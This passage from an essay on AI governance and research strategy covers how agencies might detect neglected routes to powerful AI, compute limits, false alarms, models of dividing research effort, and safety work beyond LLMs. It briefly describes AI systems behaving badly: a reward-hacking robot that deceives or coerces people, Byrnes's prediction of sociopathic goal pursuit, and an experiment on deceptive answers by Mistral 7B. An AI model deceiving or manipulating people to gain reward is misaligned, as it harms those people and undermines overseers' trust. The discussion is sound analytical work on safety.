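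Secrecy matters less in Byrnes's version, because he expects the crucial work on toy models to be public. He is pessimistic about regulating the people who publish it, since a government would have to restrict researchers who had done nothing visibly dangerous, based on a theory that most experts reject.

One of his readers goes a bit too far in concluding that, if a gaming GPU is enough for AGI, AI governance has no chance and the only remaining hope is to work out how to make AGI safe before anyone invents it. Inspecting data centres would do very little good, but a government that learned of the method early might still fund work on its safety or prepare for its effects, even if it couldn't stop anyone from using it.

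A method might also start on a small computer but need a large one to become powerful. A reader in Katja Grace's discussion of Bostrom warned that when a new AI technology appears, the world usually already has many times the hardware it needs. The same reader thought an agreement made in advance might limit the hardware available to AGI for a while. Such a limit could provide more time if Ryan Greenblatt is right that early versions of a brain-like method would be inefficient.

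### What governments have built

Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2021 that governments measure AI progress themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, they recommended testing AI systems already in use and tracking research through papers and benchmarks. They wanted governments to start with small pilot projects and build expertise, so officials would depend less on what companies chose to tell them.

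Governments have since built much of the testing half. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart. The EU has an AI Office and a panel of independent scientists who can alert it to a dangerous model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also committed to embedding outside evaluators, who would have access much like that of employees and could test unreleased models.

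All of this mainly targets companies that already lead the field. A tester with full access to the next Claude or GPT will learn a lot about LLMs, but nothing about an unusual learning rule in a student's public code.

The tracking half of the plan comes closer to what the argument requires, and governments already have some experience with it. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched FUSE, a programme to detect emerging technologies by using computers to analyse huge numbers of papers and patents in several languages. Georgetown University's Map of Science groups papers by their citations and predicts which groups will grow unusually fast.

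Such tools are good at detecting growing interest in an approach. They are less useful for an approach that few people cite, and important papers can go almost uncited for decades, as the sleeping beauties did. An agency looking for neglected approaches would have to judge the work itself, as grant reviewers do, and might well share the field's prejudices.

### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's 2025 draft of an international agreement goes much further. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require oversight of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

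Even these limits would not reliably stop a very efficient method. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP a second in training, so a cluster of 16 could perform the 3 × 10²³ FLOP of a human lifetime in about a year and a half, and nobody would have to register the cluster. Its operators would be breaking the rules if they didn't declare the run, but inspectors would have no list of places to look. A model could be trained on Byrnes's gaming GPU for a year without reaching any of the draft's thresholds.

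The draft therefore also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to enforce, such as work on more efficient training methods. Inspectors would get information from people as well as hardware, including through interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.

This is a consistent response to the strong version of the argument. If one idea can make a small computer dangerous, limits on compute stop being useful once somebody publishes the idea. But the response would do serious harm to science. An improvement that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train also makes a medical model cheaper to train, and a university group working on efficient learning would need permission for what is now ordinary research. Somebody would also have to decide which ideas bring superintelligence closer, and experts have often been unable to tell.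 A regulator who trusted expert opinion in 1975 would probably have restricted symbolic AI and left neural networks alone.

Cryptography provides a small precedent for restricting published research. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was trying to patent, but withdrew it within months after an outcry. In the early 1980s some researchers voluntarily agreed to show papers to the National Security Agency before publication, but public research kept growing. Controls on published ideas were hard to sustain even in a small field with an obvious connection to military secrets. AI is a far larger field, and much of its research takes place in countries that might not sign an agreement to restrict it.

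Limits that apply only to the leading companies, like those Larsen and colleagues prefer, would intrude much less on academic freedom, but they would not restrict a small group outside those companies.

### Fifty false alarms

Suppose an agency decides to screen everything. It lists 1,000 unusual approaches, of which two really could lead to powerful AI. Its test catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average it will flag 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 real approaches and 0.05 × 998 = 49.9 duds, so the chance that a flagged approach is real is

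1.8 / (1.8 + 49.9) ≈ 3.5%

The agency would have about 52 flags, and fewer than two of them would be right. Even a very good test would give this result because real cases are so rare, and nobody has a test that good. If there were no real approaches, the agency would still have 50 flags and might not find out for decades that all of them were wrong.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after a project is flagged. If two experts each spend a week on every flagged project, reading the papers and rerunning the code, checking all 52 takes about two person-years, which is trivial for a government. If every flagged project is banned, the agency will shut down about 50 harmless projects to stop two dangerous ones, and many of the harmless ones will belong to small groups that are already short of money.

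A second test helps a great deal. If it passes 80% of the real approaches and 10% of the duds, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 1.4 real approaches and 5.0 duds remain. The chance that a remaining approach is real rises to 22%. However, the two tests together miss 28% of the real approaches. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because an impressive demonstration could lead both tests to pass the same dud.

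### Which signs would help?

Unusual scaling is probably the best available sign of an unexpected route to powerful AI. A new method often starts out worse than the established one, so its rate of improvement may be more informative than its score on a small test. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute cuts the old method's error by 20% and the new method's by 40%, and the new method starts with twice the error. After two such increases, the new method is still 12.5% worse, but after three it is 16% better. An agency could predict this by running both methods at two small sizes, without running the larger tests.

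The transformer behaved somewhat like this, as its advantage over LSTMs grew with scale. But many methods improve quickly at first and then level off. Others can look unpromising early on, as neural networks did for years because they lacked the data and hardware that would have shown how well they scaled.

You can't tell what a system will be able to do from a trend in loss, even a reliable one. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). If this is true of LLMs, which thousands of people have studied for years, a government should not expect to predict the abilities of an unfamiliar method from a graph.

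Data efficiency is another natural sign to watch for, because people learn from far less text than LLMs do. Watching for it would have raised some false alarms, including EfficientZero in 2021 and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model in 2025. ARC Prize's tests of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model are a good example of a follow-up check, because they gave reason to worry less about its unusual design.

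Another possible sign is a system that works out language for itself instead of copying human text, as Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to do, but this sign could give false alarms. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simple agents that invented a small shared vocabulary to coordinate their movements, and powerful AI did not follow. A stricter sign would be a single system that kept gaining unrelated abilities with no human examples and no change to its code.

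An agency could also watch for researchers in a small field who stop publishing at about the same time. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar disappearance would be weaker evidence today, because AI companies routinely keep their methods secret for commercial reasons.

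### Would a published watch list speed up the work?

It easily could. In the example above, someone who picked at random from the full list of 1,000 approaches would have a 0.2% chance of picking a real one, while someone who picked from the 52 flagged approaches would have a 3.5% chance, about 17 times as high. The agency would have done the hard part of an investor's job and given away the result. A leading lab could assign AI agents to test all 52.

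Drawing attention to an idea can be dangerous even when every fact about it is already public, a risk Bostrom calls an "attention hazard". The risk is greatest for the neglected approaches that the argument is about, because obscurity is much of what holds them back. Naming a particular learning rule with three published papers might bring it much more attention, while adding neurosymbolic AI to a list would bring it very little, since many researchers and investors already know about it.

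The agency could publish its criteria but keep the names on its list secret. Outside scientists could then criticize the criteria, but a group that wanted to avoid attention would also learn which results to leave out of its papers. Keeping the criteria secret too would avoid this, but mistakes in the list would be hard to correct, because the people best able to explain why an approach is harmless are usually the ones working on it, and they would not know it was on the list.

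## Dividing research effort among approaches

An agency that published a watch list might steer money towards neglected approaches by accident. Funders can also do this on purpose, and philosophers and economists have tried to work out when they should. Most of their work is about science in general and assumes that success is good, which may not be true of powerful AI.

### Kitcher's two methods

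In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston, but by 1804 chemists had abandoned the theory. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines that on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49, until an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier reversed the figures and all the chemists promptly changed sides. Each of them would have behaved rationally, but Kitcher thinks the community would have been badly run, because with the evidence so close somebody should have been working on each theory.

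He thinks a stubborn minority can be useful even when it is probably wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous proofs that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift.

Kitcher works out the mathematics for a simpler case. Some chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that the photographs give any one person a better chance, so they all use the photographs, and they still haven't found the structure.

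Suppose that n people using method i have a chance pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)) of finding the answer. Here pᵢ is the most that any number of people could achieve with that method, and k measures how much each person adds. If only one of the methods can work and there are N chemists, the best number to put on the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

For 100 chemists, with p₁ = 60% for the photographs, p₂ = 10% for the models, and k = 0.1, the formula puts 59 on photographs and 41 on models, for a 70% chance of success. If all 100 use photographs, the chance is only 60%, because the last 41 chemists add almost nothing. With k = 0.01, however, 100 chemists are too few to exhaust even the better method, so all of them should use it.

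The case for dividing AI researchers among several approaches gets stronger as more of them join the leading one. The incumbents' spending suggests that they don't think LLM research is close to saturated.

Researchers who only want to use the best method would not divide themselves sensibly without being told to, but Kitcher argues that researchers who want a prize might. If everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, an unpopular method is attractive because fewer people would compete for the prize if that method succeeded. In the example, nine chemists switch to models and 91 stay, which gives a 66% chance of success. This gives some support to Paul Christiano's belief that a valuable prize draws people to different routes.

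Leaving researchers to switch methods individually works less well if a method needs a critical mass of people to make progress. A researcher who switches alone then gains nothing, and a large community can stay stuck on one method, much as economists fear when researchers crowd into a leading technology. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group to another method. CIFAR's programme did something similar for neural networks by bringing scattered researchers together.

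The model also assumes that everyone knows each method's chances and how many people are using it. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticized it, and in a project description also called *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg proposes an alternative in which research approaches are points on a landscape, height represents payoff, and scientists learn the terrain only by exploring it. These scientists' position is closer to that of someone choosing among neglected approaches to AI.

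### When bad luck spreads

Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, modeled how a community can drop the better option by mistake, and published two versions of the model, in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains how the model works and tests it over a much wider range of settings.

In the 2007 version, researchers choose between a familiar method, A, which succeeds exactly half the time, and a new method, B, which succeeds 50.1% of the time. They know A's success rate but can't tell whether B's is 50.1% or 49.9%. Each round has three steps:

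1. Everyone who thinks B is probably better tries it 1,000 times, and everyone else uses A.
2. The researchers see their own results and those of the people they are connected to.
3. They use Bayes's rule to update the probability that B is better.

Researchers learn nothing about B by using A. If they all come to doubt B, they stop testing it and never find out that they were wrong. This can easily happen, because 1,000 trials of B produce fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time.

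Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw all the results with groups arranged in a ring, where each person saw only two neighbours' results. The rings took longer but were right more often, because a run of bad luck with the better method discouraged only a few people and the others kept testing it.

In the 2010 version he also gave researchers strong initial opinions, which kept them from abandoning B too soon. But when he combined strong opinions with sparse communication, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds. He concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options properly and then ends.

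Limiting communication helped only under some conditions. With ten researchers, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the benefit disappeared once B succeeded at least 52.5% of the time. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected groups chose correctly 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the rings always chose correctly but took 1,977 rounds. *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed other assumptions in the model and found that the effect of communication depends heavily on the context.

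Transient diversity helped in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss, but they point out that there are better ways to get it than hiding data. A few stubborn or curious people can keep testing the less promising option while everyone sees all the results. For AI, this suggests paying some researchers to continue with unpopular approaches, but it gives no reason for them to work in secret.

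Later research has cast doubt on Zollman's historical example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant kind. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers. In the usual account, too many scientists had believed Palmer. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analysed English-language papers from the decade before Palmer's study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory.

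The history of the perceptron is similar, since neural networks were already losing support before Minsky and Papert's book came out. In both cases, researchers also had a rival approach that seemed to be working. Doctors could treat ulcers by reducing stomach acid, and symbolic programs were improving quickly. A funder who wants to sustain an approach may need to worry more about a successful rival than about one discouraging publication.

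Perhaps a field wouldn't need stubborn people if individuals kept an open mind. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists who each hold two theories of combustion, one based on phlogiston and one on oxygen, and keep track of how well each predicts. When the evidence changed, these scientists went through a period of doubt and then switched to oxygen. In another test, half of them observed only the gas that burning absorbs and half observed only the change in weight. When the two groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers kept favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups settled on oxygen.

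But in these simulations, scientists receive evidence regardless of what they believe. AI research is more like Zollman's model, because nobody learns how a new method performs at scale until somebody pays to train a model with it.

### Which project to try first

A funder also has to choose the order in which to try approaches. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, considered a searcher who tries projects one at a time, pays for each trial, can stop at any point, and uses only the best result. He showed that the searcher should give each project a "reservation price", the result the searcher would already need to have to be indifferent about trying that project. The searcher tries the project with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best result so far beats the reservation price of every remaining project.

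If a project costs c and pays R with probability p, and otherwise pays nothing, its reservation price is

z = (pR − c)/p = R − c/p

Here are two projects that each cost 1 to try:

| | Sure thing | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it works | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that it works | 100% | 5% |
| Expected net return | 9 | 4 |
| Reservation price | 9 | 80 |

The searcher should try the long shot first, although its expected return is less than half that of the sure thing. If the long shot works, the searcher doesn't need to pay for the sure thing, and if it fails, the searcher has lost 1 and can still try the sure thing.

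The order makes very little difference, though. Starting with the long shot is worth 12.55 on average, and starting with the sure thing is worth 12.50, because the searcher should then try the long shot anyway. Since the sure thing alone is worth 9, nearly all of the gain comes from trying both. The difference is similarly small in Weitzman's own example about two ways to make a product more cheaply, where the values are 56.3 and 55.9.

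Someone who can try only one of the two projects should choose the sure thing, and Weitzman notes that his rule does not apply when the searcher can try only some of the options. This limitation is a problem for research because a large funder can pay for many long shots, but a doctoral student writes only one thesis. Students may therefore sensibly avoid ideas that a funder would like them to try.

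The result also depends on the long shot's chance of working, and no one can tell whether an obscure learning method has a 1% or a 5% chance of leading to something important. If the chance is 1% instead of 5%, the long shot's reservation price falls from 80 to 0, and the searcher shouldn't pursue it. The two projects have equal reservation prices when the chance is about 1.1%.

Weitzman admits that many of his assumptions are unrealistic, and research on AI breaks most of them:

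- He assumes that a trial settles whether a project works. Neural networks failed for years because they lacked hardware and data.
- Projects succeed or fail independently in his model, but AlexNet's success with images made neural networks look more promising for many other tasks.
- The searcher tries one project at a time and pays the full cost at the start. Real laboratories run several at once and can stop halfway.
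- The list of projects is fixed, whereas researchers keep having new ideas.

Another assumption is that the searcher must try an option before using it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval 2017) shows that dropping this assumption can change both the order in which to try options and when to stop. Weitzman thought his rule could still serve as a rough guide, and the basic point that a small chance of a large payoff can be valuable seems sound.

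### When success could be dangerous

Under the rule, how bad a project's worst results are has no effect on its reservation price, because the searcher can leave a bad result unused. This makes the rule a poor fit for powerful AI, since developers may not have that option with a dangerous method, especially after they have published it.

In a footnote, Weitzman mentions one way to include danger, which is to give each trial some chance of a "catastrophic accident" that ends the search and wipes out the rewards. A 10% chance would cut the long shot's reservation price from 80 to 24. The chance would have to reach 26% to put the long shot below the sure thing.

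Even this understates the concern about AI. In the accident, the searcher loses only the rewards, and it can happen whether or not the project works. People who worry about AI fear losses far larger than the gains, especially if the project succeeds.

Suppose success is worth 100 if methods for keeping the new AI safe are ready and −1,000 if they are not. If there is a 50% chance that they are not ready, trying the long shot has an expected value of −23.5. If safety research first reduces that chance to 5%, the expected value is +1.25. The project is therefore worth doing only if the safety research comes first, whereas the order hardly mattered before.

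The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the usual argument for funding neglected ideas can become an argument against funding them. Funding that revives an overlooked approach to building powerful AI also leaves less time to learn how to control it.

Some people think certain alternatives deserve funding because they would be safer than LLMs. Douglas Lenat and Gary Marcus made a similar argument for Cyc, whose users can check every step of its reasoning. One of Steven Byrnes's readers hopes that a brain-like AI could be altruistic for the same reasons some people are, and thinks handing the world to many very clever, kind humans would be a decent plan.

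Byrnes disagrees, and wrote in his 2025 essay that inventing the next approach is "part of the problem", whatever its inventors say about safety. He expects brain-like AI to learn mainly from rewards, to plan ahead, and to imitate people much less than LLMs do. He thinks such a system would by default pursue its goals like a ruthless sociopath. In an interview in early 2026, he reluctantly put the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 90%, largely because he expects this change of approach.

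The case for safer alternatives is weaker if they would not stay safe as they became more capable. Cyc is easy to check, but it never became powerful, and the sidelined approaches that have succeeded did so mostly in combination with neural networks. A hybrid would still contain a neural network, which nobody can check. Anyone who wants funding for an approach because it is safe should therefore have some reason to think it would stay safe with greater capability.

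Byrnes's objection is also limited to AI that works roughly as he thinks the brain does. A different alternative might be easier to control than LLMs.

If a cautious funder refuses to support an approach, somebody else may pay for it. Another of Byrnes's readers asked whether people who care about safety would then have to win the race themselves. A refusal that only delays the discovery is still useful if safety researchers use the extra time well, but it achieves much less if nobody is working on the safety of that approach.

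### Safety research that does not assume LLMs

Byrnes works at the Astera Institute on how to build a brain-like AI that people could live with, and he does much less work on LLMs than most people in AI safety.

Byrnes concentrates on the reward function, the rule that determines what a system is rewarded for during training. A good one is hard to write. A robot rewarded whenever people looked pleased might learn to deceive them or force them to smile. Byrnes thinks human brains also learn largely from innate rewards, yet most people come to care about their friends. If he can find out which rewards produce these social instincts, developers might be able to give an AI something similar. He spent years on the neuroscience and says he made a lot of progress. More recently he has been trying to apply it to reinforcement learning.

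This work mostly avoids the conflict between capability and safety, since it concerns what to reward a system for, not how to make it learn faster. Its main weakness is that no brain-like AI exists to test it on, so a theory of human kindness could contain a small error that nobody notices until a developer relies on it.

AE Studio, a software company that used to develop brain–computer interfaces, has an agenda called "neglected approaches", meaning neglected ways of making AI safe, but not necessarily neglected ways of building it. The company argues that a handful of popular ideas get the money and talent in alignment, the effort to make AI systems want what people want them to. It therefore takes "many shots on goal", pursuing unlikely ideas in the hope that at least one will work.

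AE Studio has more than 160 staff and uses the profits of its consulting business to help pay for this research. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of about 15 full-time people work on it.

The company's best-known idea is self-other overlap, which comes from research on human empathy. Researchers train a model so that its internal activity is similar when it reasons about itself and when it reasons about someone else. In one of the company's experiments, this reduced deceptive answers by Mistral 7B, a small LLM, from 73.6% to 17.2%. The scenarios were short and artificial, so the result doesn't show that the method would stop a much more capable system from deceiving people on purpose.

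AE Studio's *AE and AI Alignment* also describes an experiment in which neural networks learned to predict their own internal states as an extra task, which changed how the networks worked. One later paper is about LLMs that report having subjective experiences. Another project, GRAM, uses modules meant to confine dangerous knowledge so that someone can switch it off. An office of the US Defense Department has assessed GRAM as "awardable". This makes it easier for government buyers to purchase, but isn't evidence that it works.

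These are real results, but most concern LLMs and all concern neural networks. Some might carry over to a quite different kind of AI. Self-other overlap, for example, needs only a system with internal activity that developers can measure and train. Still, the agenda mainly divides effort among ways of making today's kind of AI safe, and a funder who wants to prepare for a quite different kind would have to fund other work.

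AE Studio also looks for methods that make a model both safer and more capable, which Shallow Review calls "negative alignment taxes". The company reasons that developers will keep a safety method if removing it would make their product worse. This is probably true, and such methods would solve a serious practical problem. But a method that makes AI more capable also brings powerful AI closer, so Byrnes's objection to capability research applies at least partly to this work.

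### How much should go to it?

Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on LLMs. LLMs already exist, so researchers can test safety methods on them now and find out whether they work. If the first AGI is an LLM with some additions, this work will apply to it almost directly. And if LLMs end up doing much of the research on whatever replaces them, making LLMs trustworthy may be the best protection against successors that can't be trusted.

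The opposite case depends mostly on timing. If Byrnes is right that a new approach could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years, researchers who wait for it to appear will have almost no time to work on it.

There seems to be no published breakdown of safety funding between work on LLMs and work that does not assume them. Shallow Review's estimate of 15 people is one of the few relevant figures, and even those people work mostly on LLMs. The second category is probably very small.

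Kitcher's formula gives a rough idea of what the division should be. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the first AGI will be based on LLMs and a 20% chance that it will not, and that safety work on one case doesn't help with the other. The best division then depends on how likely safety researchers would be to succeed if they all prepared for the same case:

| Chance of being ready for a case if everyone works on it | Best share for work that does not assume LLMs |
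|---|---|
| 63% | 0% |
| 86% | 15% |
| 95% | 27% |
| 99% | 36% |

The forecast about AI is the same in every row, but the best share ranges from nothing to more than a third. Two people who agree about the future of LLMs can therefore disagree about funding if one thinks LLM safety research still badly needs more people and the other thinks it will soon have enough. In the last row, dividing the researchers raises the overall chance of being ready from 79% to 93%.

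Work on a system that does not exist yet is probably less productive than work on an existing one. Even if each person doing it achieved a tenth as much, the share in the last row would fall only from 36% to 24%. Any overlap between the two kinds of work would also change the figures.

A more serious problem is that the formula makes the first few researchers in an area the most productive. This favours putting at least a little money into almost anything neglected. If safety research on brain-like AI needs a critical mass, one or two people may achieve very little, and a funder should either pay for a large enough group or spend the money on LLMs.
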